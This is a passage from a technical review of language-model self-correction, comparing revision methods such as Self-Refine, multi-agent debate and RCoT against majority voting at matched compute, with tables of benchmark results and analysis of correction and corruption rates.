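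## Majority voting at the same cost

Two rounds of the self-correction that Huang and colleagues tested take five model calls per question, and three rounds of Self-Refine take seven. Comparing either method with a single answer therefore mixes the effect of revising with the effect of making more calls. The same number of calls could instead produce new attempts at the problem, and a majority vote can choose among them without an answer key. In a *matched-budget* comparison, each method uses the same number of model responses or tokens. Most claims that revision helps with arithmetic look weaker in such comparisons, though one large study from 2025 found the opposite.

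### How a vote picks an answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency. The model writes *m* independent solutions, and a program reads off the final answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ and returns

argmax over *a* of Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

The term 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) is 1 if solution *i* ended in *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*. The reasoning behind each answer does not affect the count.

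In one of their examples, the task is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions got 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. In a vote among these three, 25 wins by two to one. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer while incorrect ones reach different answers.

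The right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on each of two problems. On the first, its errors split evenly between two wrong answers, at 30% each. On the second, they all land on the same wrong answer. If a random draw settles ties, as in the formal treatment in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the vote succeeds this often:

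| Samples | Errors split 30/30 | One wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% |
| 9 | 49% | 27% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% |

On the second problem, extra samples make the vote more likely to settle on the wrong answer, because the model gives that answer most often. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe the same behaviour in *Reasoning in Token Economies* for the case where answers are counted only as right or wrong. As samples are added, the vote's chance of being correct approaches 1 if the model is right more than half the time and 0 if it is right less often. Convergence is slow when the model is right about half the time. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. This share is voting's counterpart to the limit *c*/(*c* + γ) for repeated revision.

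### The original gains

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared a majority vote over 40 answers with one greedy answer. The table gives their results for PaLM-540B and for code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.

| Benchmark | PaLM, one answer | PaLM, 40 votes | GPT-3, one answer | GPT-3, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| SVAMP | 79.0% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| AQuA | 35.8% | 48.3% | 39.8% | 52.0% |
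| ASDiv | 74.0% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| AddSub | 91.9% | 93.7% | 89.4% | 91.6% |

The gains are large, but the budgets are 40 to 1, so this table has the same flaw as a comparison of Self-Refine with a single answer. A second experiment held the number of samples fixed. An older GPT-3 gained much less from choosing the solution it had given the highest probability than from choosing the most common answer, so drawing more samples does not by itself explain the gain from voting.

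Voting also works with fewer than 40 samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10, which usually capture most of the gain. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) stopped sampling once the answers agreed well enough. Over 17 datasets, this cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.2 and lowered average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, which rules out most essays and emails. It also does little for a model that is nearly always wrong. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

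### Debate against a vote

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. A vote over the last round gives the result. The paper that proposed the version Huang and colleagues tested had compared three debaters with a vote over three samples, although three debaters produce nine responses in two rounds of debate, counting their initial answers. Huang and colleagues reran the debate with the original prompt on the whole GSM8K test set, using the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5, and compared it with votes over the same number of responses.

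| Responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate seems to do slightly better than a majority vote over three responses. Compared with a vote over the same number of responses, it scores 2.1 points lower after one round and 5.2 lower after two. A vote over the debaters' first three answers would already have scored about 82.5%. The next six responses, which the debaters wrote after reading each other's answers, added half a point, while six more independent samples added 5.7.

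Wang, Jain and colleagues offer an explanation. They ran six GPT-3.5 debaters for three rounds and measured how varied the answers were in each. Variety fell from round to round, as one would expect if the debaters were copying one another, including their mistakes. Independent samples can't influence each other this way.

They also argue for comparing methods by tokens instead of responses. Each debater has to read the others' solutions, so a response in a debate uses more tokens than an independent sample, and matching by responses gives debate an unfair advantage. With at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, voting matched or beat debate and Reflexion (a method in which the model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again) on all five datasets in that comparison. The one clear exception came in a separate comparison on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, where GPT-4 did far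 better with a search over partial solutions than with voting, even after they accounted for the large amount of compute the search used. GPT-3.5 did worse with the same search.

### Voting, Self-Refine and RCoT on seven datasets

Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 and viewed feedback more favourably. Their method, RCoT, has the model reconstruct the problem from its solution and turns any mismatch with the original problem into feedback. They tested ChatGPT on the six arithmetic benchmarks and Date.

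| Benchmark | Vote, 30 samples | Self-Refine, first answer | Self-Refine, one revision | RCoT, one trial | RCoT, three trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| AQuA | 70.8% | 45.2% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 72.8% |
| AddSub | 88.6% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Date | 80.0% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| SingleEq | 92.9% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
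| ASDiv | 90.2% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| SVAMP | 80.4% | 75.2% | 76.8% | 79.7% | 81.2% |
| Average | 83.5% | 74.7% | 76.1% | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| Tokens per problem | 5,615 | 190 | 3,108 | 1,831 | 5,453 |

Self-Refine gained 1.4 points on average from its first revision and nothing from four more. That gain took about 2,900 tokens per problem, enough for about 15 more votes at 187 tokens per sample. The four later revisions raised the total only to 3,368 tokens, because by then the model had usually declared the solution correct and stopped.

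Self-Refine nevertheless has the best scores on AddSub and SingleEq. Xue and colleagues attribute these scores to the programs it writes, which avoid arithmetic errors. The first programs already scored 90.6% and 97.6%, and revision added only 0.8 and 0.4 points. On Date, by contrast, the first programs scored 51.3%, while ChatGPT scored 66.7% when it reasoned in words. The gap between Self-Refine and voting in this table is therefore partly due to the difference between writing programs and reasoning in words. Comparing Self-Refine with a vote over programs would have removed that difference.

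With three trials, RCoT beat majority voting over 30 answers by one point on average, at slightly lower cost, and was ahead on every dataset except Date. This is the best evidence in the paper that feedback can beat voting. However, the three-trial version also takes a vote, so the result compares voting over three answers that have each been through RCoT with voting over 30 that have not.

The claim that a single RCoT trial can match majority voting with a third of the compute is weaker. One trial uses about as much compute as ten votes, but Xue and colleagues compared it with 30. If most of the gain from voting comes from the first ten votes, ten might have scored nearly as well as 30 while using about the same compute as RCoT.

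The AQuA result is also hard to explain. One trial scored 56.3%, and three trials combined scored 72.8%. If a single trial answers a five-option question correctly with probability *p*, a vote over three such trials, with ties broken at random, is correct with probability at most *p*(0.75 + 1.5*p* − 1.25*p*²), which never exceeds 1.2*p*. For any mix of easy and hard questions, voting could therefore raise 56.3% to at most 67.6%. Either the trials in the vote were more accurate than the one reported alone, or they were combined by some method other than a plain vote.

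### Two scores for the same baseline

On GSM8K, Xue and colleagues found that a majority vote over 30 answers raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 2.6 points, from 79.0% for a single answer to 81.6%. Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 11.5 points, from 76.7% to 88.2%. Both used versions of the same model, but the larger vote scored lower despite starting from a higher single-answer accuracy.

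Xue and colleagues used three random subsets of 256 questions instead of the full test set, but random variation in the questions would explain only about three points of the 6.6-point difference. The prompts differed, and the model releases may have too. Small choices in sampling or in extracting the final answer can also matter, since a vote is lost if the program misreads it.

The difference between the two papers' voting scores, whatever its cause, matters for the claim that feedback beats voting. RCoT's lead over voting on GSM8K was 1.6 points, a quarter of that difference. Its best result there, 83.2%, is lower than what Huang and colleagues got from six votes. RCoT might also have scored higher in their setup, so this doesn't prove that it would have lost to voting there. But the voting baseline varies too much between the papers for such a small lead to settle whether feedback is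 better.

### Matched budgets since 2025

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran a more careful version of the comparison on small open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote 16 independent solutions. Mirzaei drew smaller groups from this pool to estimate the accuracy of voting with any number of samples up to 16, then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. No method had access to the answer key. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

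| Model and benchmark | One greedy answer | Self-Refine, three rounds | Vote at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six settings, three rounds of criticism and rewriting gave exactly the same accuracy as one greedy answer, while using roughly five times as much compute or more. Either the rewrites changed almost nothing, or they corrected as many answers as they spoiled. Mirzaei made 36 comparisons between voting and the other methods, which also included debate and Reflexion. None of these methods was reliably better than voting in any comparison, and ten comparisons showed a reliably worse result. Each benchmark contributed only 150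 questions, so the comparisons could have missed a true advantage of two or three points, and the models are far smaller than the current leading ones.

One of these tests separates the effect of the model's judgment from the effect of extra compute. The model wrote eight solutions and picked the one it thought best, and Mirzaei also took a majority vote over the same eight. On MATH-500, the 3B model scored 52.0% by picking and 69.3% by voting. For the 7B model, the gap was two points or less, too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models seem to get better at choosing among finished answers, but the 7B model still did worse than voting when it rewrote them.

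In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested several models that write out long reasoning before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, voting over independent solutions beat chains of up to eight successive answers. Within the chains, prompting with only "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems.

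Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Taking a vote over the successive answers didn't close the gap. The longer input didn't explain it either, at least on programming tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the question. But successive solutions resembled each other more than independent ones did, and the models' thinking was shorter when an earlier answer was in view. In one chain, Qwen3-14B repeated nearly the same argument and the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735. Because the comparison matched the number of solutions and not the number of tokens, the chains also generated fewer tokens, and part of their deficit may come from the shorter thinking.

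*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. It revises each solution until a revision reproduces it word for word, then uses the remaining computation to generate fresh solutions and takes a vote. With equal computation, a 7B mathematics model using this method tied with pure voting on three of five benchmarks and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Most of the gain came from the fresh solutions. On MATH-500, the method scored 84.6%, compared with 81.5% when it revised its first four solutions and added no new ones. A plain chain of sampled revisions got worse with more computation, falling from 79.3% to 59.0%.

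In their results across models, the mixture beat voting by an average of 1.3 points where revision repaired clearly more answers than it spoiled, but lost by 8.7 points where revision spoiled more than it repaired. The mixture was faster than a vote with the same accuracy. It took a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one graphics processor, against 176.5 for the vote, because the model can check unchanged text in parallel.

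### A result in favour of revision

Sharma and Chopra (2025) report the opposite result in *The Sequential Edge*. They tested five open models, comparing three, six or nine independent chains of reasoning with the same number of successive steps, each building on the last. Successive steps did better in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six independent chains.

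The limit of 4,096 tokens per chain or step may have produced much of this difference, because that is short for a hard competition problem. An independent chain that reaches the limit gives no usable answer, and adding more truncated chains doesn't help, whereas a successive step can continue from where the last one stopped. The results fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3 model's vote scored 43.3% with three chains and 40.0% with nine, and the model's 46.7-point gap between the two methods on AIME 2025 shrank to 12.1 points on GPQA-Diamond. If so, the experiment compares one long attempt with several truncated ones, and is weaker evidence of whether models can correct finished answers. Single comparisons are also noisy because each AIME set has only 30 questions, though noise can't explain 43 wins out of 45.

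*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when voting should beat longer thinking. With a large enough budget, voting wins if shared failures, where every sample goes wrong, are rarer than the failures that remain however long one model thinks. In the paper's worked example, voting wins when the correlation between failures is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking wins at 0.5 or 0.8. Extreme cases of shared failure include a token limit that cuts off every chain on the same hard problem and a misleading question that every sample misreads in the same way.

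Voting helps less as models improve. In Mirzaei's experiments, 16 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 70.1% to 80.9% for the smallest model but only from 90.1% to 93.4% for the largest. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that for a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one pass, a single sample is enough for most problems. On benchmarks where models already score this high, a revision method can tie with voting simply because neither has many errors left to fix.

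## Newer models revising without any outside signal

Most of the evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models. Models released since 2025 do better on some tasks. When given instructions for checking a logic puzzle, they improve their own answers by a wide margin without an answer key or program. On expert questions that they can't easily check, accuracy sometimes rises too, but the changes look more like second guesses than corrections. On grade-school arithmetic, they make so few mistakes that revision can barely raise their accuracy.

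### Puzzles that a model can check for itself

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks according to what a second look could contribute. The task that is easiest to check is Boolean satisfiability. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each clause has at least one true part.

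The other tasks were BBEH (23 types of hard reasoning problem), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (an expert-level test), and three word games. Five models, all using greedy decoding, answered each question and then revised the answer. On BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, they wrote a separate critique before revising. On satisfiability, the revision prompt instructed the model to act as a strict verifier, check the clauses one by one, and give a corrected assignment if any clause failed.

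All five models improved on satisfiability, and revision removed about two thirds of the initial errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without spoiling a single right answer. Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, which gives the correction rate *c* and the corruption rate γ. These are the figures for DeepSeek V3.1:

| Benchmark | First answer | After revision | *c* | γ |
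|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 6.8% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

Accuracy rises in every row, but only the first gain looks like the result of the model checking its answers. On satisfiability, DeepSeek corrected 34 of its 50 wrong answers and changed one of its 184 right answers to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it began with 27 right answers out of 200 and changed 17 of them to wrong ones. A model that could recognise its right answers would not change most of them. Its score still rose because it began with far more wrong answers than right ones, and 30 of those 173 wrong answers became right.

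That gain may also be due to chance. Stav and colleagues mark it as significant, but if each of the 47 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 17 would occur about 8% of the time. The final score of 20% is what random guessing would average on questions with five options.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or resampling. This matters less for the satisfiability puzzles, where revision corrected 34 answers and spoiled one. A vote over two answers does no better than a single answer, and solving each puzzle again with the same prompt should spoil about as many answers as it corrects, so neither would explain that result. For BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, where revision took three calls, a vote over three answers could plausibly do as well, but nobody has tested this on these models.

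The more serious doubt about satisfiability concerns the first prompt. It asks the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the revision prompt includes instructions for checking clause by clause. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt added no facts about the puzzle, but it did add this procedure. A first prompt with the same procedure might have prevented many of the errors. Kamoi and colleagues warn against weak first prompts for this reason.

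### Where checking is easy and revision still fails

To see whether verifiability also mattered within BBEH, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 problem types for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Average gains from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores by 6.1 points on multistep arithmetic and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

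The pattern has large exceptions. Bracket matching, the problem type with the highest verifiability rating, gained only 3.1 points. Zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a verifiability rating of 36 out of 100. Each type had only about 40 questions, so some of this is probably noise.

The same model can also revise well on one task and badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned none of its right answers wrong on satisfiability, but it turned 38% of them wrong on the multiple-choice half of BBEH, where its accuracy slipped from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, it had to give a one-word clue that would lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. It changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, so it was hardly selecting which clues to keep, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Frequent changes aren't always harmful.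 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues, and its average score rose from 1.198 to 1.289.

The Game of 24 is a harder case for the idea that checkability is what matters. The player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, so checking an answer takes one short calculation. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on it. They report changes as shares of all problems, which convert to these rates:

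| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | *c* | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33.7% | 33% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 52.0% | 33% | 45% |

Like DeepSeek V3.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o lost a large share of its right answers, but it had few to begin with, so its overall score did not show the loss clearly. o3-mini corrected 11 of its 13 errors but also changed 11 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed right answers to wrong ones on almost a third of all the problems.

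Part of that loss may be measurement error. Another method in the same comparison, which has the model fill in a checklist about its answer, took o3-mini from 86.7% to exactly zero. It is more likely that the grader didn't accept the format of the revised answers than that o3-mini replaced every correct answer with a wrong one. The same could have happened to some of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Even so, an easily checked answer doesn't help if the model doesn't check it. The satisfiability prompt specified what to check and in what order. That difference between the prompts may explain much of the difference in results, but no experiment has tried both prompts on the same puzzles.

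### Correction, or a better prompt?

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 correction methods on their benchmark, CorrectBench. They conclude that self-correction substantially improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Their table also includes a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, with no revision. Chain-of-Verification, in the last row below, has the model test its draft by writing and answering questions about it.

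| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5% | 61.2% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 92.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 16.5% |
| Self-Refine | 91.7% | 69.5% | 81.8% | 40.7% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2% | 71.1% | 79.3% | 37.4% |

On GSM8K, Self-Refine scored 5.3 points higher than the plain prompt, and the step-by-step prompt scored 5.5 points higher than the plain prompt in a single call. The apparent gain from self-correction was therefore no larger than the gain from a better first prompt.

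The baselines in the other columns, which look more favourable to revision, are suspect. On GPQA, whose science questions have four options each, both single-answer prompts scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 63.4% with the plain prompt, behind GPT-3.5 at 79.1%. Scores this low suggest that some first answers were cut off or in a form the grader couldn't read. A second pass that only restated such an answer clearly would count as a correction.

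In a separate cost comparison on 150 MATH problems, Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0% with an average of 2,019 tokens, and the step-by-step prompt scored 69.5% with 1,804. Chain-of-Verification solved about eight more problems with 12% more tokens, which is a respectable result if it holds up. Tie and colleagues did not include a majority vote in the comparison.

In Wan and colleagues' own method, Self-Thought, the model answers once and then writes a structured description of the task instead of criticizing its answer. The description covers the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem, and the model uses it to solve the problem again. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8%. It corrected 83% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The gains were smaller for models that reason at length before answering. Averaged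 over five tasks, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%.

Wan and colleagues compared Self-Thought with majority voting, and on o3-mini it matched or beat the vote. But they used as many votes as revision rounds, and each round takes two calls. Including the first answer, three rounds take seven calls, compared with three for the vote, and five rounds take 11 calls, compared with five. The result therefore doesn't show that Self-Thought outperforms voting with the same number of calls.

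It is also unclear whether the method corrects anything, because a description of the task might help just as much if the model wrote it before its first answer. Wan and colleagues tested a variant that used the description prompt to answer directly, and it did worse on competition maths. But that variant combined both steps, so the result doesn't show whether the second pass needed a first answer.

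### Checking within a single response

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. In it, they often reach an answer, write that it may be wrong, and work through the problem again. This is also revision without an outside signal, but no one has to prompt the model to revise.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning models gain from reflection, which they define as the text after the first line that states a possible final answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and used another model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer. More than 90% of reflections arrived at the same answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to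 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues consider this a small benefit, but the 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. Another experiment in the same paper gives a better estimate. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore cut the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth.

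Stopping early saved about 4,500 tokens per problem. Generating another full solution for voting would take more than twice that many, so the checking seems to be a reasonable use of tokens for this model. Accuracy also rose with reflection in all eight models, whereas a separate request to revise often lowers it.

The count excludes mistakes that a model corrects before it states its first answer. If a model writes down a wrong intermediate result, fixes it two lines later and then gives a correct answer, the problem counts as solved on the first try. Much of the useful self-checking may happen before the first answer.

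Kang and colleagues also studied why training on long reasoning helps. They fine-tuned two small models on responses that contained either one candidate answer or six. Training on six answers raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1.

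Ordinary chat models often fail to start checking at all. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. If the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected. If its own reply began that way, it stopped there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

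A blind spot of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, on tests ranging from trivial sums to GSM8K solutions with planted mistakes. Appending the word "Wait" to the wrong answer reduced it by 89.3%.

Tsui attributes this to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

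"Wait" doesn't tell a model whether its answer is right, so it works as a very short prompt to recheck. But Tsui added it only after wrong answers, so the results don't show how often it would make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore seems to explain only a small part of why models fail to correct natural errors.

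More recent models also struggle to choose among finished answers. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), had GPT-5.4-mini write eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one solution was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports this as 36% of the possible gain over a single solution, which implies that a single solution would be right about 35% of the time. The model's choices therefore raised accuracy by about seven points, and perfect choices would have added about 13 more. Majority voting didn't close the gap. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points when a stronger model from another company made the choice, and fell by 2.3 when a weaker one did.

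### How little corruption a strong model can afford

By the break-even condition, the amount of corruption that a model can afford shrinks towards zero as its first answers approach 100% accuracy.

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, the harder maths set MATH, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. After revising, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while the other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three that didn't lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%, a threshold Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful revision.

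The boundary can't apply in every case, because it depends on the model's starting accuracy. With a correction rate of 10%, a model that starts at 95% can have a γ of up to 0.53% without losing accuracy, which is close to the reported figure. A model that starts lower can have a much higher γ. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, had a γ of 63% on Humanity's Last Exam without losing accuracy.

Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer before revising it. Its corruption rate dropped from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can account for a loss of at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. Verification kept the model from spoiling correct answers, but the model still fixed almost no wrong ones. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the correction rate will take training.

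Reitich measured both rates on GSM8K in a slightly different setting, where one small model wrote two answers and another chose between them. This selection step corrected 12% of wrong answers and made 1.6% of right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. At a starting accuracy of 95%, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The low corruption rate also depended on the order of the answers. In a test with four candidates per question, the original answer normally came first, and the choosing model replaced 1.7% of the correct originals with wrong answers. After Reitich shuffled the candidates, that rate rose to 8.4%. The model's preference for the first candidate had been protecting correct answers. For code, the rate depended on what the model saw. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs, it broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when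 it also saw material from another model.

Tie and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification corrected 36% of its wrong answers on AQuA and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 81.3% of its first answers were already right, these rates imply a net gain of only a quarter of a percentage point. On GPQA, where 32.3% of its first answers were right, similar rates imply a gain of almost 19 points.

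Reasoning models can still improve by revising their answers on tasks where their initial accuracy is low enough. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning improved from 74.0% to 78.3% on a task about inferring causes from correlations. The open model gpt-oss-20b improved from 82.5% to 85.1% on yes-or-no reading questions, using a filter that accepted or rejected each revision.

Newer models have little room for improvement on GSM8K. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, scored 95.8% and 95.1% on CorrectBench's sample of about 100 questions. The table shows how results on the full test set of 1,319 questions change as accuracy rises further, for a model that repairs 30% of its errors.

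| First-answer accuracy | Wrong answers | *c*/γ needed to break even | Right answers it can spoil before losing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 132 | 9 | 40 |
| 95% | 66 | 19 | 20 |
| 97% | 40 | 32 | 12 |
| 99% | 13 | 99 | 4 |

A correction rate of 30% is high for a strong model. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), and changing just 5 of its 470 right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain.

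Faulty questions leave even less room for improvement. The test set may contain as many as 26 of them, which could account for most of the 40 questions that a model with 97% accuracy gets wrong. Perhaps 14 real errors would remain, and fixing all of them would add about one percentage point. To measure the effect of feedback on these problems, researchers therefore need an older or weaker model, or a set of questions that the model has already failed.

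## Naming the misread condition in a maths problem

In 2023, ChatGPT got about a fifth of GSM8K wrong, and Xue and colleagues used those errors to compare a prompt to recheck the answer, a verdict on it, and an explanation of the mistake. ChatGPT wrote the feedback in one experiment, and the researchers wrote it in another. With the researchers' explanations, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 94.6%. This is good evidence that detailed feedback helps, but pointing out misread conditions can't account for the whole gain.

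### Three ways to misread a problem

A solution whose calculations are all correct can still be wrong if it misreads the problem. Xue and colleagues look for three kinds of misreading.

An *overlooked condition* is stated in the problem but not used in the solution. In one problem, Mary has two potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, received 18 more yesterday, and will give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40 and left out the 18 new plants.

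An *invented condition* is in the solution but not in the problem, like the 16-pound boxes in the bridge problem.

With a *misread question*, the model uses the right facts but answers a different question. In one problem, a mailman delivers four pieces of junk mail to each house, and there are 12 houses in each of 81 blocks. The problem asks how many pieces he should give each block. The answer is 48, but ChatGPT gave the total for all the blocks, 3,888.

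An error can belong to two of these groups. For example, a model that replaces a number in the problem with a different one has overlooked the original condition and invented a new one.

### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

RCoT ("reversing chain-of-thought") relies on the fact that a reader can usually reconstruct a problem from its full solution. If the model misread the problem, the problem reconstructed from its solution should differ from the original. ChatGPT carries out every step itself without an answer key, so the method is intrinsic self-correction.

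In the example that Xue and colleagues work through, Lana has 72 extra nickels and puts them into stacks of 8, and the question is how many stacks she can make. ChatGPT divided by 5 instead, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents. It got 14.4 and rounded down to 14. RCoT then proceeds as follows:

1. ChatGPT sees only the solution and writes a problem that would lead to it. In the new version, Lana has 72 extra nickels and wants to stack them in piles of 5.
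2. It splits both versions into lists of conditions. The original has 72 nickels and stacks of 8. The reconstruction has 72 nickels and piles of 5.
3. It takes each condition in turn and decides whether it follows from the other list. The stacks of 8 don't follow from the reconstruction, so the solution overlooked them. The piles of 5 don't follow from the original, so the solution invented them.
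4. It compares the two questions. Both ask for the number of stacks, so ChatGPT read the question correctly.
5. A template turns the differences into feedback. The message states that the answer contains mistakes, lists the ignored condition and the invented one, and adds ChatGPT's reasons from step 3.
6. ChatGPT revises its solution, dividing 72 by 8 to get 9.

If steps 3 and 4 find no difference, the first answer stands.

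Step 3 takes *m* + *n* checks, where *m* is the number of conditions in the original problem and *n* is the number in the reconstruction. The paper gives *nm*, but each condition is compared with the whole of the other list in a single check. The nickels problem needs four checks, and the full procedure takes about nine calls after the first answer.

The feedback on Lana's nickels only repeats a fact from the problem, so it gives ChatGPT no new information. This makes RCoT a cleaner test of detailed feedback than a message that might contain part of the answer.

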